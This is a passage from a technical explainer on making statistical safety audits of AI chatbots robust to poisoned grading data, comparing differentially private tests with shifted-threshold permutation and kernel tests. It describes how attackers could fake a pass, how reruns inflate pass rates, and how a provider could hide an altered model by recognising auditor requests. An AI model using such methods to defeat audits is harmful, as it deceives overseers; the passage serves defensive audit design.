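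Such a level is achievable because Laplace noise has an exponential tail, and in the chatbot test each further poisoned record lowers the cut-off by only one reply. A permutation test would need about 10^44 shuffles to reach it. Georgiev and Hopkins observe that the best private methods for many estimation problems already have very small failure probabilities, and so already have this robustness.

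### Approximate, Gaussian and additive privacy

The looser version of differential privacy, which adds a small constant δ to the bound, is called approximate. The chain argument still works, but every later step multiplies the δ from the earlier ones:

p_r ≤ e^(rε) × p₀ + δ × (e^(rε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1).

Georgiev and Hopkins use the looser bound e^(rε) × (p₀ + rδ). Even under the tighter bound, the term containing δ grows quickly with the number of poisoned records. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, it is a negligible 0.000016 for 10 records but 0.21 for 100. The bound would then allow a false-pass probability of 21 percent even for a test that never passed an unsafe system on clean data. Adjusting the test's level cannot remove this term, so a δ small enough for privacy may be far too large for a safety test.

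*Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) describes privacy by how hard it is to tell two neighbouring datasets apart from the output. A procedure is μ-Gaussian private if this is at least as hard as telling a normal distribution with mean 0 from one with mean μ, both with variance 1, from a single draw. Adding normal noise with standard deviation Δ/μ to a statistic achieves it. For r records μ becomes rμ, and a test with level α₀ on clean data has a false-pass probability of at most

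Φ( Φ⁻¹(α₀) + rμ ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. (The bound is a concave function of the clean probability, so it survives the averaging over honest datasets.) The adjusted level is Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) − rμ).

A fair comparison gives the Gaussian noise the same standard deviation as Laplace noise with ε = 0.1, which makes μ about 0.07. The adjusted level for α = 5 percent is then 0.009 for 10 records, about half the Laplace figure, and roughly 10^(−18) for 100 records. The gap makes Gaussian noise look worse than it is, because its thinner tails make it easier for a test to reach a very small level.

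Under a purely additive guarantee (ε = 0), changing one record shifts the probability of a pass by at most δ, and changing r records shifts it by at most rδ. Testing on a random subsample provides such a guarantee. If a developer tests 1,000 replies chosen at random from a million graded ones, an altered record matters only if it lands in the subsample, so δ is 0.001. Ten altered records can therefore raise the false-pass rate by at most 1 percentage point, and the designer can keep that rate within 5 percent by running the test at 4 percent. Fifty altered records would use up the full 5 percent allowance.

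*Differential privacy and data poisoning*, a blog post that sets out the informal argument, calls the additive form "exactly what you'd want" because the damage grows only in proportion to the number of fake accounts. This suits a recommendation system, where a small shift does little harm. It is less attractive when the permitted false-pass rate α is small, because rδ has to fit within α. A multiplicative bound works better there, since multiplying a very small probability by 2.7 still gives a small one. For example, with Laplace noise at ε = 0.1, one record can shift a probability by up to 4.9 percentage points, nearly all of a 5 percent allowance. Using the multiplicative bound, the designer can account for the same record by lowering the test's level from 5 to 4.5 percent.

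*Gaussian Differential Privacy* gives one rule for groups that covers all these variants, and shows that no proof can improve it in general. For ε-privacy and small probabilities, the rule yields exactly e^(rε). A designer who wants a tighter bound has to know more about the particular test.

### What the attacker knows

*The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) proves that a test of whether the mean of a high-dimensional normal distribution is zero can need more data to withstand an attacker who sees the clean data than one who does not. Group privacy covers both kinds of attacker, so it does not require the data to be secret.

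The guarantee depends on keeping the test's random draws secret from the attacker. The proof compares the probability of a pass on two fixed datasets, and X′ is no longer fixed if the attacker chooses it after seeing the draws. In the subsampling example, an attacker who knows which 1,000 replies the test will use can put every altered record among them, and the protection disappears. When the test adds Laplace noise to a count, knowing the noise in advance doesn't improve the attack, because the attacker's best move is always to remove as many harmful replies as possible. But a developer who knows the noise could wait for a favourable draw before submitting a system. The practical answer in both cases is to freeze the dataset first, then have someone the developer doesn't control make the random draws.

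### Choosing r

The designer has to set an upper limit r on the number of poisoned records before running the test. But the attacker chooses how many records to poison, as *Differential privacy and data poisoning* acknowledges, and has no reason to stay within that limit.

One partial reply is to turn the question round. Canonne and colleagues note that assuming a known corruption rate costs nothing in their setting, because an algorithm can work out the largest rate it could tolerate with the data it has. A safety test can do something similar. Suppose the noisy count yields a p-value, the smallest level at which the system would pass. The system then passes for every r up to

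ln(α/p)/ε.

With α = 5 percent, ε = 0.1 and a p-value of 0.0001, this comes to 62 records. A regulator can accept the pass if they think an attacker could have altered at most 40 records, but not if they think it could have been 100. Someone must still judge how many records an attacker could have altered, because that number can't be calculated from the data.

The number of changes to guard against also depends on how neighbouring datasets are defined. Here they have equal size, which suits an attacker who replaces records. Other work, including *Robust and Differentially Private Mean Estimation*, defines neighbours by adding or removing one record. Under that definition, each replacement counts as two changes, a removal and an addition, so guarding against r replacements requires 2r in the formula.

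### One source with many records

A limit on poisoned records may allow far fewer dishonest people, because one person can control many records. Suppose 20 graders each mark 50 of the chatbot's 1,000 replies. A single dishonest grader controls 50 records, and with ε = 0.1 those records can raise the probability of a pass by a factor of up to 148. *Differential privacy and data poisoning* gives a similar example from film ratings. Netflix's dataset had about 500,000 users and an average of 5,000 ratings per film, so if 1 percent of users were malicious and all rated the same film, they would add as many ratings as an average film receives.

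The usual remedy is to change the unit of privacy, so that neighbouring datasets differ in one person's whole contribution. The formula then uses the number of dishonest people instead of the number of poisoned records. For a simple count, one grader can now change the result by 50, so Δ is 50 and the noise has to be 50 times as large for the same ε.

Better methods use the fact that each honest person supplies many draws from the same distribution. *Efficient and Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions with Person-Level Privacy* (Kamath, Majid and colleagues, 2026) studies n people who each contribute m samples, when an attacker may corrupt every sample from a fraction η of the people. If an analyst pools all the samples, the attacker can cause an error of about η in the estimated distribution, however much data there is. Keeping each person's batch separate can reduce this error to about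 η/√m. The averages of honest batches cluster more tightly as m grows, which makes a corrupted batch far from the cluster easier to detect.

Kamath and colleagues give polynomial-time private algorithms that come within a logarithmic factor of this error. These algorithms estimate distributions and do not run pass-or-fail tests. They also assume that honest people's data come from nearly the same distribution, and any difference between people adds error in proportion to its size. Graders who see the same kinds of prompts but differ in strictness would fit that assumption poorly.

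Person-level privacy helps only if one attacker cannot pose as many different people. The blog post therefore suggests applying the privacy guarantee to something that is hard to create, such as an established account, and using other methods to detect very large groups of fake accounts.

### Running the test until it passes

A randomised test can give a different result each time, so a developer whose system fails may run it again. Suppose the data contain 50 harmful replies and the cut-off for the noisy count is 12.7, as before. The chatbot has a 1.2 percent chance of passing a single run. If the developer runs the test 100 times with fresh noise and reports only the best result, the chance of a pass rises to about 70 percent, even with no poisoned records.

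Repetition also weakens the privacy guarantee. By basic composition, if each of k runs is ε-private, their combined outputs are kε-private. After 100 runs at ε = 0.1, the total is 10, and a single altered record could change the probability of some combination of outputs by a factor of 22,000. Gaussian privacy weakens more slowly because μ grows by a factor of √k, which is 10 for 100 runs. Georgiev and Hopkins raise the same problem for estimation. Repeating a randomised algorithm is the usual way to make it more reliable, but they write that with a private algorithm "naive repetition causes privacy leakage".

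There are two good ways to handle repeated runs. The designer can fix the number of runs k beforehand and divide the adjusted level by k, which keeps the probability that any run gives a false pass below α, even under attack. More simply, the designer can draw the noise once, store the noisy count and base every later calculation on it. Further processing of a private output cannot weaken its guarantee, so anyone may recompute the verdict as often as they like. Both methods work only if someone can check that the developer did not discard earlier runs.

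### Safe systems can still fail

Everything so far limits false passes, but so would a test that failed every system. The private chatbot test is better than that, though not by as much as a developer would want. When it guards against 12 poisoned records with ε = 0.1, a chatbot with a true harmful-reply rate of 3 percent passes about 10 percent of the time on clean data, compared with 94 percent in the original test. Even a chatbot that never gives a harmful reply fails 14 percent of the time, because the noise alone can push its count above the cut-off. Raising ε to 0.3 increases the 3 percent chatbot's pass rate to just under a fifth.

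Group privacy also applies to the other verdict. Poisoning r records can raise the probability that a safe system fails by at most a factor of e^(rε), which limits sabotage by someone such as a competitor. This bound is useful only if the system rarely fails on clean data. In their analysis of power, Schrab and Kim choose ε to account for both errors, passing an unsafe system and failing a safe one. If the designer wants each error to stay below 5 percent under attack, their formula sets ε at about 4/r, and each error then has to be below roughly 0.09 percent on clean data. A designer can always get the first error that low by making the test stricter, but getting the second that low requires enough records or a system that is well inside the safety limit.

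## Shifting the threshold instead of adding noise

A private test resists poisoning because no single record can move its statistic far. The noise hides whose records are in the data, so a designer who only wants to prevent false passes can leave it out. The designer can instead work out how far r records could move the statistic and make the threshold stricter by that amount.

### The chatbot audit without noise

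The audit of 1,000 replies again tests the null hypothesis that at least 5 percent of the chatbot's replies are harmful. In this example, an attacker can replace up to 10 graded replies. The figures use the normal approximation to the count of harmful replies, which is within about a percentage point of the exact values here.

The uncorrected limit is again 38, and a chatbot with a true rate of 5 percent passes about 5 percent of the time on clean data. If the attacker swaps 10 harmful replies for harmless ones, the chatbot passes whenever the original count was 48 or lower, which happens 41 percent of the time.

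Ten replacements can lower the count by at most 10, so the designer lowers the limit from 38 to 28. If the poisoned count is 28 or lower, the honest count was 38 or lower, which happens with an unsafe chatbot at most about 5 percent of the time. This proof holds for every attack that replaces 10 replies, even if the attacker has read all 1,000 and knows the limit.

Adding Laplace noise with ε = 0.1 lowers the limit that keeps false passes at 5 percent on clean data from 38 to 24.6. This drop of 13.4 replies only compensates for the noise and gives no protection against poisoning. Using the level adjustment to guard against 10 poisoned replies lowers the limit by another 10, to 14.6, which is the same drop as without noise.

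| Test | Prompts | Limit | False passes under attack | Passes with a true rate of 3% | Passes with a true rate of 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 1,000 | 38 | 41% | 94% | 40% |
| Corrected | 1,000 | 28 | 5% | 39% | 3% |
| Laplace noise, ε = 0.1 | 1,000 | 14.6 | 5% | 12% | 5% |
| Uncorrected | 10,000 | 463 | 11% | over 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Corrected | 10,000 | 453 | 5% | over 99.9% | 99.7% |
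| Laplace noise, ε = 0.1 | 10,000 | 445.2 | 4% | over 99.9% | 97% |

With 1,000 prompts, protection even without noise lowers the pass rate of a chatbot with a true rate of 3 percent from 94 to 39 percent. Adding noise lowers it further, to 12 percent. Changing ε helps somewhat, but the best choice, near 0.3, only raises the noisy test's pass rate to about 25 percent. At a true rate of 4 percent, neither test is of much use, and the noisy test passes the chatbot slightly more often than the corrected one because noise occasionally produces a lucky pass.

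With 10,000 prompts, the correction barely reduces an acceptable chatbot's chance of passing. The correction is still 10 replies, but the standard deviation of the count has grown from 6.9 to 21.8. This assumes the attacker can still alter only 10 replies. If they could alter 1 percent of the records, or 100 replies, the corrected limit would be 363, and a chatbot with a true rate of 4 percent would pass only 3 percent of the time. More prompts would not help it, because the correction would always equal one percentage point, so the audit would in effect require a rate below 4 percent instead of 5.

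### Why privacy requires noise

The corrected audit is not private. *Differentially Private Uniformly Most Powerful Tests for Binomial Data* (Awan and Slavković, 2018) points out that a differentially private procedure cannot be a deterministic function of the data. Without noise, altering one record can turn a certain fail into a certain pass, which no finite ε allows. Here that happens when the number of harmful replies drops from 29 to 28.

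A defence against poisoning can tolerate this jump because it only has to limit the false-pass probability averaged over honest datasets, and an unsafe chatbot rarely produces a dataset within 10 replies of the jump. Differential privacy rules the jump out because its guarantee has to hold for every dataset, however unlikely.

Awan and Slavković also derive the most powerful private test for a count. Each time the number of harmful replies falls by one, the test's probability of passing grows by the full factor e^ε, until the matching limit on the probability of failing slows this growth. An analyst can run the test by adding noise from a distribution very close to Laplace. In the audit, ordinary Laplace noise comes within a fraction of a percentage point of this optimum. The 12 percent pass rate therefore results from requiring ε = 0.1 at the adjusted level, and no other choice of noise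 would raise it noticeably.

### When the data determine the threshold

The audit's designer can calculate the limit of 38 before seeing any data. Many tests have no limit that can be calculated in advance. Suppose a developer has to show that a new safeguard reduces harm. Graders score 1,000 replies with the safeguard and 1,000 without it for harm, on a scale from 0 to 1. The statistic T is the mean score without the safeguard minus the mean score with it, and the null hypothesis is that the safeguard changes nothing. How large T can get by chance depends on the distribution of the scores, which nobody knows.

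A permutation test solves this by shuffling the data. Schrab and Kim add one step to it:

1. Compute T₀, the value of the statistic on the data as received.
2. Shuffle the 2,000 scores between the two groups B times, and compute the statistic each time, giving T₁ to T_B.
3. Find the critical value q, the smallest of these B + 1 values that is at least as large as a share 1 − α of them. With 500 shuffles and α at 5 percent, it is the 476th smallest of 501.
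4. Reject the null hypothesis only if T₀ is greater than q + 2rΔ.

Changing one score moves one group's mean by at most 1/1,000, whichever group the shuffle puts it in, so Δ is 0.001. To guard against 10 poisoned scores, the safeguard's test statistic must exceed the ordinary critical value by 0.02.

The factor is 2 because the attacker can influence both sides of the comparison. Ten poisoned records can raise T₀ by up to 10Δ. The analyst computes q from the same data, so the poisoned records may also lower q by up to 10Δ. In the audit, the limit was fixed in advance, so rΔ was enough.

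To prove that the test is valid, let U₀ to U_B be the values that the same shuffles would have given on the honest data, and let u be their critical value. Shuffling both datasets in the same way leaves them different in at most r records, so T_i and U_i are never more than rΔ apart. If every number in a list moves by at most rΔ, so does any quantile of the list, and q is therefore at least u − rΔ. Whenever T₀ > q + 2rΔ, it follows that

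U₀ ≥ T₀ − rΔ > q + rΔ ≥ u.

The poisoned data can therefore pass only if the honest data would have passed the ordinary permutation test. Under the null hypothesis every ordering of the honest records is equally likely, so U₀ exceeds u with probability at most α.

This argument works at any sample size and for any statistic with finite sensitivity. It also holds even if the attacker knows the shuffles, provided the honest records were drawn independently of them, because the inequality is true for each set of shuffles separately. Unlike a private test, the shifted test doesn't have to keep its random draws secret from the attacker, so an auditor can publish the shuffles in advance and anyone can reproduce the verdict.

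The shift of 2rΔ is often larger than needed to counter the attack. Fake scores extreme enough to raise T₀ also spread out the shuffled values, which tends to raise q, so a real attacker will seldom manage to push T₀ and q in opposite directions by the full amount.

### The private permutation test

Kim and Schrab (2026), in *Differentially Private Permutation Tests*, built the private counterpart, which Schrab and Kim later adapted to resist poisoning. It uses the same shuffles but adds independent Laplace noise to each value:

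M_i = T_i + (2Δ/ε) × noise of scale 1.

The test rejects the null hypothesis if M₀ is greater than the critical value calculated from M₀ to M_B. A cruder design would make each of the B + 1 values private separately and divide ε among them. With 500 shuffles, the noise would then have a scale of 501Δ/ε instead of 2Δ/ε and would usually hide the signal.

Kim and Schrab avoid this because the verdict depends on only two quantities, the original statistic and the critical value. Protecting both requires twice the noise needed for one. They attribute this factor of 2 to not knowing the statistic's distribution under the null hypothesis, and it falls to 1 when that distribution is known. Schrab and Kim's threshold shift contains a factor of 2 for the same reason.

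On clean data, the private test keeps the correct level with any amount of noise, including none, because adding independent noise from the same distribution to every value leaves the values exchangeable under the null hypothesis. Against poisoned data, the private test has to run at the lower, adjusted level, whereas the shifted test stays at level α and moves its threshold.

The lower level also makes the private test slower. Under the power theorems, keeping both error probabilities below 5 percent requires about 6,100 shuffles for the shifted test and about 50,000 for the private one.

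### A statistic for whole distributions

A difference in means can miss a change in behaviour that leaves the mean alone. A new version of a chatbot might give more very harmful replies and fewer mildly harmful ones, for example. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares entire distributions. It needs a kernel, a function k that measures how similar two records are. The common Gaussian kernel equals 1 for identical records and approaches 0 as they move apart. Then

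MMD² = average similarity within the first sample + average similarity within the second − 2 × average similarity between the samples.

If both samples come from the same distribution, records are about as similar across the samples as within them, and the result is close to zero. With a suitable kernel, such as the Gaussian, the MMD of two distributions is exactly zero only if they are identical.

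The sensitivity of the estimated MMD is at most √(2K)/n, where K is the largest value the kernel can take and n is the size of the smaller sample. To see why, picture each record as a vector, with k as the dot product of two such vectors. The MMD is then the distance between the two samples' average vectors. Replacing record x by x′ moves one average by 1/n of the distance between their vectors, and the square of that distance is

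k(x, x) + k(x′, x′) − 2k(x, x′) ≤ 2K.

For a Gaussian kernel, K is 1, so Δ is about 1.41/n. With 2,000 records in each sample and r = 200, the threshold rises by 0.28. The MMD cannot exceed 1.41.

The bound holds even for extreme records, because the kernel limits what any record can contribute. By Kim and Schrab's general formula, the largest gap between two empirical cumulative distribution functions also has a bounded sensitivity, 1/n. The Wasserstein distance (the average distance records must move to turn one sample into the other) lacks this protection, because its sensitivity is proportional to the full range of the data, which may be infinite.

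The choice of estimator also affects power. Statisticians often prefer an unbiased version of MMD² that leaves out each record's comparison with itself. Kim and Schrab show that this version has higher sensitivity, and that private tests based on it lose power when ε is small. A test with a shifted threshold uses the same Δ, so it would lose power too.

### How small a difference the test can detect

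For two samples of similar size, Schrab and Kim prove that the shifted MMD test has high power if the true MMD between the distributions is at least a constant times the larger of

√( ln(e/α) / n ) and r/n.

(This assumes the permitted probability of missing a difference is also α.) The square-root term comes from the usual sampling error, and r/n comes from poisoning. They also prove that no test can do better by more than a constant factor.

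An example with two coins shows why no test can beat r/n. Suppose one coin lands heads with probability 1/2 and the other with probability 1/2 + r/(2n). We can match up n tosses of each coin so that they differ in only r/2 places on average. An attacker who can change r tosses can therefore turn one coin's results into results typical of the other at least half the time, and no statistic computed from the altered tosses can undo this.

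Ignoring the logarithm, the two expressions are equal when r is about √n, or about 100 poisoned records among 10,000 and 1,000 among a million. Up to that point, the smallest detectable difference still shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the constant can be large enough to matter. In the audit of 1,000 prompts, √n is about 32 and the attacker controlled only 10 replies, yet guarding against them cut the pass rate of a good chatbot from 94 to 39 percent.

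When ε is about 4/r, as Schrab and Kim recommend, the private test reaches the same rate. In theory, the two methods therefore differ only by a constant factor, and experiments are needed to show how large it is.

### The experiments

Schrab and Kim compared the shifted tests, the private tests and ordinary permutation tests on four tasks. They used Gaussian kernels, 500 shuffles and a 5 percent significance level, and averaged the results over 200 repetitions. Two tasks involved testing whether two samples have the same distribution. The other two involved testing whether the two halves of each paired record are independent, using a kernel measure of dependence called the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC).

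| Question | Data | Records | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution? | Gaussian, 50 dimensions | 2,000 per sample | 200, 500, 800 |
| Same distribution? | Film reviews as word counts | 1,000 per sample | 100, 200, 300 |
| Independent? | Gaussian, 50 dimensions | 2,000 pairs | 25, 50, 100 |
| Independent? | Film reviews as word counts | 3,000 pairs | 25, 50, 75 |

In each case the null hypothesis was true of the original data. The experimenters replaced more and more records and recorded how often each test rejected the null hypothesis. A robust test should reject it at most 5 percent of the time when r or fewer records are replaced. When more than r were replaced, the experimenters counted a rejection as a correct detection.

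The ordinary tests worked well on clean data but always rejected once some records were corrupted. Both kinds of robust test kept their rejection rates below 5 percent with up to r corrupted records in all four tasks. Past a certain number of corrupted records, the shifted tests' rejection rate rose quickly to 100 percent. The private tests' rejection rate began to rise at about the same point but climbed slowly, and the shifted tests had much higher power throughout.

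That point can lie well beyond r. Each corrupted record adds at most Δ to the statistic, while the threshold is 2rΔ above the critical value, so the shifted test can hardly reject before about 2r records have changed. With r = 800, that is 1,600 of the 2,000 records in the corrupted sample. Schrab and Kim call it remarkable that their test can detect any difference in such a setting, though the difference it detected was close to total.

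The r values for independence tests are smaller, which fits HSIC's higher sensitivity. With Gaussian kernels, that sensitivity is about 4/n, nearly three times that of the MMD, so the threshold must shift further for each poisoned record.

The attacks were also crude. In the Gaussian two-sample task, the replacement records were centred at 1,000 in every dimension, 10,000 standard deviations from the genuine ones. The fake film reviews in the two-sample task averaged about 63,000 words. A range check would have caught either attack. These experiments confirm that ordinary tests are fragile and private tests lose power, but the guarantee against subtle attacks comes from the proof.

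The number of shuffles may also explain some of the private tests' disadvantage. With 500 shuffles, a private test at α = 5 percent can reject only if rε is about 3.2 or lower, but the theory recommends 4. The audit comparison avoids this complication, and the noisy test was still 25 to 39 percent weaker there, even at its best ε.

### Kernel tests with no limit on one record

The method needs a finite Δ, which some kernel tests lack. Liu and Briol (2025) showed in *On the Robustness of Kernel Goodness-of-Fit Tests* that one popular family is not robust. These tests check whether a single sample fits a model given by a formula. Their statistic, the kernel Stein discrepancy, depends on the slope of the model's log density at each record. For a standard normal model that slope is −x, whose magnitude grows without limit as x moves away from zero.

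One outlier can therefore make the statistic arbitrarily large, so no finite shift of the threshold is enough. Liu and Briol prove that, for many such models, the probability of rejecting a correct model can rise from α to 1 as the sample grows. This requires only that the expected number of outliers also grows, however slowly.

Their remedy begins by giving distant records less weight, for instance by multiplying the kernel by 1/√(1 + x²) for each of the two records it compares. This bounds the statistic much as Panacea's clipping bounds importance weights. The reweighted test withstands contamination as long as the number of bad records grows more slowly than √n, the same limit Schrab and Kim found for the MMD. Weights that fall off faster than necessary reduce power because the test misses real differences far from the centre.

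A constant share η of bad records still defeats the reweighted test once the sample is large enough, so Liu and Briol also subtract η√τ from the statistic, where τ is the largest value their modified kernel can take. This again shifts the threshold in proportion to r/n. Their guarantee is weaker than Schrab and Kim's because it covers only bad records that do not depend on the good ones, and it holds only in the limit of large samples.

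Liu and Briol compared their test with Schrab and Kim's on 500 records from a normal model, allowing for 5 percent contamination. Both tests kept false rejections within the permitted level, but Schrab and Kim's was more conservative. Liu and Briol attribute this to the stronger attacker it guards against.

It also needs a second sample drawn from the model, which can be slow to produce. For one 50-dimensional model, simulating 500 records took 58 seconds on average, while Liu and Briol's test took 0.84 seconds.

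### When "no difference" counts as a pass

So far, a pass has meant rejecting the null hypothesis, so an attacker wanted to fake an effect. Some audits instead compare a system with an approved version and pass it if the test finds no difference, so the attacker wants to hide a difference.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) carried out such an audit in *Model Equality Testing*, though not with poisoned data. Companies that sell access to open language models may run cheaper, altered versions without telling customers. The researchers used an MMD test to compare replies from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with replies from the weights Meta had published. The test flagged 11 of the 31 services.

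The other 20 may not be faithful copies, because a service can escape detection when the sample is small. In simulations with known alterations and about 10 replies per prompt, Gao and colleagues found that the test had a median power of 77.4 percent. It was much weaker at detecting models run at half precision.

Poisoning and the shifted threshold both make this worse. Against an ordinary permutation test, an attacker who alters r records can lower T₀ by rΔ and raise q by rΔ, which may hide a difference even if the honest statistic exceeds its critical value by 2rΔ. Shifting the threshold up adds another 2rΔ, doubling this margin, so Schrab and Kim can guarantee detection only when the honest statistic exceeds its critical value by more than 4rΔ.

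For the MMD with a Gaussian kernel, 4rΔ reaches 1.41, the largest value the MMD can take, when r is a quarter of the smaller sample. For any larger r, the guarantee is empty. Schrab and Kim note that their experiments can be read in reverse, as a real difference that an attacker gradually conceals. Suppose the test is set to resist r = 800 poisoned records and compares two samples of 2,000 that have nothing in common. An attacker who alters 400 records in one sample to match the other, half the number the test is set to resist, leaves only 1,600 different, which is too few for the test to detect.

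The designer could shift the threshold down, to q − 2rΔ. By the same reasoning as before, the poisoned data would fail whenever the honest data would have failed the ordinary test. But the lower threshold would also fail many honest systems. With 250 replies on each side and 20 poisoned records, the shift is 0.23, while two honest samples of that size have an MMD of less than 0.09 on average. The threshold would normally be negative, in which case no system could pass.

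A better solution is to change the null hypothesis. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) assumes that the two distributions differ by at least a chosen margin θ, and rejects this only if the estimated MMD is far enough below θ. A pass is then positive evidence of similarity, the type I error is again the false pass, and a system fails if there is too little data.

They offer two ways to set the critical value. One uses a normal approximation and can allow too many false passes when θ is small. The other resamples the data and controls false passes better, but has less power.

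Both assume clean data, but the threshold shift now helps the designer. Poisoning r records can lower the estimated MMD by at most rΔ, so the designer can lower the threshold by that amount. With 2,000 records per sample and r = 20, this is only 0.014. The allowance for sampling error should be fixed in advance. If the analyst computes it by resampling the poisoned data, one bad record may appear several times in a resample, and a correction of rΔ might not cover its effect.

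The designer also has to choose θ larger than rΔ, or no system can pass. No choice of θ helps against a provider that recognises the auditor's requests and answers all of them with the approved model, because the provider then controls every record in its sample.

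## Whether privacy and robustness imply each other

A defence against poisoning does not need privacy, since the chatbot audit with a shifted threshold resists 10 poisoned replies without being private. A private test always has some resistance, because group privacy limits how much a few altered records can affect its result. Since 2009, statisticians and computer scientists have looked for more general links between privacy and robustness. They can now turn many robust methods into private ones, and some private methods are robust to large amounts of poisoning.

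### Two definitions

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any output, for every possible dataset. Robustness limits an estimator's error, and only on data that began as an honest sample. Asi and colleagues call an estimator robust if, with probability at least 1 − β over the honest data, its estimate stays within a distance λ of the true value whichever ηn records an attacker changes. The estimate may still be far from the true value on datasets that honest sampling almost never produces.

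The median is robust but not private. If 1,001 harm scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, an attacker who replaces 100 of them can move the median only from 0.5 to about 0.6. But if 501 of the scores are 1 and the other 500 are 0, changing a single 1 to a 0 moves the median from 1 to 0. The median's sensitivity Δ is therefore 1, the full range of the scores, and Laplace noise with ε = 0.1 would need a scale of Δ/ε = 10.

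*Private Robust Estimation by Stabilizing Convex Relaxations* (2021) points out a second difference. Robust methods only have to withstand outliers, but private methods must also hide the replacement of one ordinary record by another. Such a replacement might move the median by 0.001, a negligible error, but anyone who sees the exact median can still tell the two datasets apart.

A private procedure can also be useless. A safety test that ignores the data and passes every system with probability 5 percent satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0. No attack can raise its false-pass probability, but safe systems also pass only 5 percent of the time. An estimator that ignores the data and returns a random number is just as private but isn't robust, because its error is large even on clean data. Any proof that privacy implies robustness must therefore assume that the private method is already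 accurate.

### Propose-test-release

Dwork and Lei (2009) observed in *Differential Privacy and Robust Statistics* that robust estimators are "an excellent starting point" for private ones. The difficulty they faced was that robustness theorems hold with high probability over honest data, while privacy must always hold.

They worked with local sensitivity, which is the most a statistic can change when one record of the dataset at hand changes. For evenly spread scores, the median's local sensitivity is tiny. An analyst cannot simply add noise in proportion to it, because the amount of noise would then depend on the data and could reveal something about them. Dwork and Lei's solution, propose-test-release, has three steps:

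1. Propose a bound b on the local sensitivity.
2. Count how many records would have to change before the local sensitivity exceeded b, and add Laplace noise of scale 1/ε to this count.
3. If the noisy count is above ln(1/δ)/ε, release the statistic with Laplace noise of scale b/ε. Otherwise give no answer.

UC Santa Barbara's *Lecture 15* gives this version and states that it satisfies approximate differential privacy with parameters 2ε and δ. The count in step 2 is safe to use for deciding whether to answer because changing one record changes it by at most 1, so Laplace noise of scale 1/ε is enough to protect it. If the local sensitivity exceeds b, the count is zero, and the noise lifts it above the threshold with probability only δ/2.

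Suppose 100,001 scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with b = 0.002, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001. About 200 scores would have to change before one more change could move the median by more than 0.002. This exceeds the threshold of 138, so the procedure almost always returns an answer, and its noise has a scale of 0.02 instead of 10. With only 1,001 scores, b would have to be about 0.14 to reach the threshold. The noise would then have a scale of 1.4, which is too large to be useful for scores between 0 and 1.

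Giving no answer may not be a great loss. Dwork and Lei (2008) argued in a draft of their paper that if deleting one record would double a statistic, the statistic reveals little about the dataset as a whole. A designer who used the procedure in a safety test would have to treat "no answer" as a fail.

The "test" in propose-test-release checks only that the dataset is far from any dataset with high local sensitivity, not whether an AI system is safe. The terminology can be confusing because Asi and colleagues describe a related check as testing whether the input is far from "unsafe". If every reply of a chatbot had the maximum harm score of 1, the dataset would easily pass the propose-test-release check, because about half the scores would have to change before the median could move.

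Propose-test-release works for many statistics, but Asi and colleagues calculate that using it as a general way to make robust estimators private produces an error about 1/ε times as large as necessary. At ε = 0.1, that is a factor of about 10.

### From privacy to robustness

Georgiev and Hopkins start from a private method and an honest dataset, and let the user define which outputs count as good for that dataset. If the method gives a bad output with probability at most β, group privacy implies that after r changes to the dataset this probability is at most e^(rε) × β. For r = ln(1/β)/(2ε), the bound is √β, which is still very small if β is tiny.

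Suppose an auditor estimates a chatbot's harmful-reply rate from 10,000 replies by adding Laplace noise to the count, with ε = 0.1. The estimate is good if it is within 3 percentage points, or 300 replies, of the rate in the honest data. Without poisoning, the estimate is bad with probability e^(−30), about one in ten trillion. If an attacker changes 150 replies, this probability is at most e^(−15), about one in three million. An estimator with the same ε but a 1 percent failure probability without poisoning would have a much weaker robustness guarantee, because the bound reaches about 100 percent after 46 changed records.

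The outcome depends on how many extra records a method needs to become more reliable. Georgiev and Hopkins compare methods for estimating the mean of a high-dimensional distribution when at most s coordinates of the mean are non-zero. Leaving out logarithmic factors in the dimension, one method needs about

(s² + ln(1/β)) / (λ²ε)

records, and a simpler, faster one needs about

s² × ln(1/β) / (λ²ε).

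In the first formula, reducing β to e^(−s²) only doubles the number of records. The tolerated fraction, of order ln(1/β)/(εn), is then about λ²/2, however large s is. In the second formula, n grows in proportion to ln(1/β), so the fraction stays near λ²/s² even if β is much smaller. The theorem therefore establishes useful robustness for the slower method but not for the faster one. The faster method may still be robust, but its privacy doesn't guarantee robustness to a constant fraction of bad records.

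The same argument shows that some private tests need a lot of data. One standard problem is to decide whether the covariance matrix of a d-dimensional normal distribution is the identity or differs from it by a fixed amount. A test can do this with about d clean records, but needs about d² if an attacker controls a constant fraction of them. Because a test with privacy parameter ε and a very small error probability β is automatically robust, it also needs more than about d records. Georgiev and Hopkins prove that the number it needs is at least proportional to the smaller of d² and ln(1/β)/ε.

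### From robustness to privacy

The conversion in the other direction uses the inverse sensitivity mechanism. Asi and colleagues trace its central idea to a 2013 paper on genomic data. The mechanism starts from an ordinary test without noise and then randomises the verdict:

1. Run the ordinary test.
2. Find the smallest number of records that would have to change to flip its verdict. Call this the flip distance.
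3. Return the opposite verdict with probability 1 / (1 + e^(ε × flip distance / 2)), and otherwise return the ordinary one.

In the chatbot audit with 1,000 prompts and a limit of 38 harmful replies, the flip distance is easy to calculate. With 50 harmful replies the chatbot fails, and 12 of them would have to become harmless for it to pass. With ε = 1, the mechanism gives these results:

| Harmful replies | Ordinary verdict | Flip distance | Probability of passing |
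|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | pass | 9 | 99% |
| 38 | pass | 1 | 62% |
| 39 | fail | 1 | 38% |
| 45 | fail | 7 | 3% |
| 50 | fail | 12 | 0.2% |

Changing one record changes the number of records needed to reach either verdict by at most 1. This is why the mechanism is private even on datasets at the limit, where the ordinary test jumps from a certain fail to a certain pass. (The general proof divides ε by 2 because it allows for many possible outputs. With only two verdicts a direct calculation shows that the division is unnecessary, so a designer could use the full ε and get more reliable results.)

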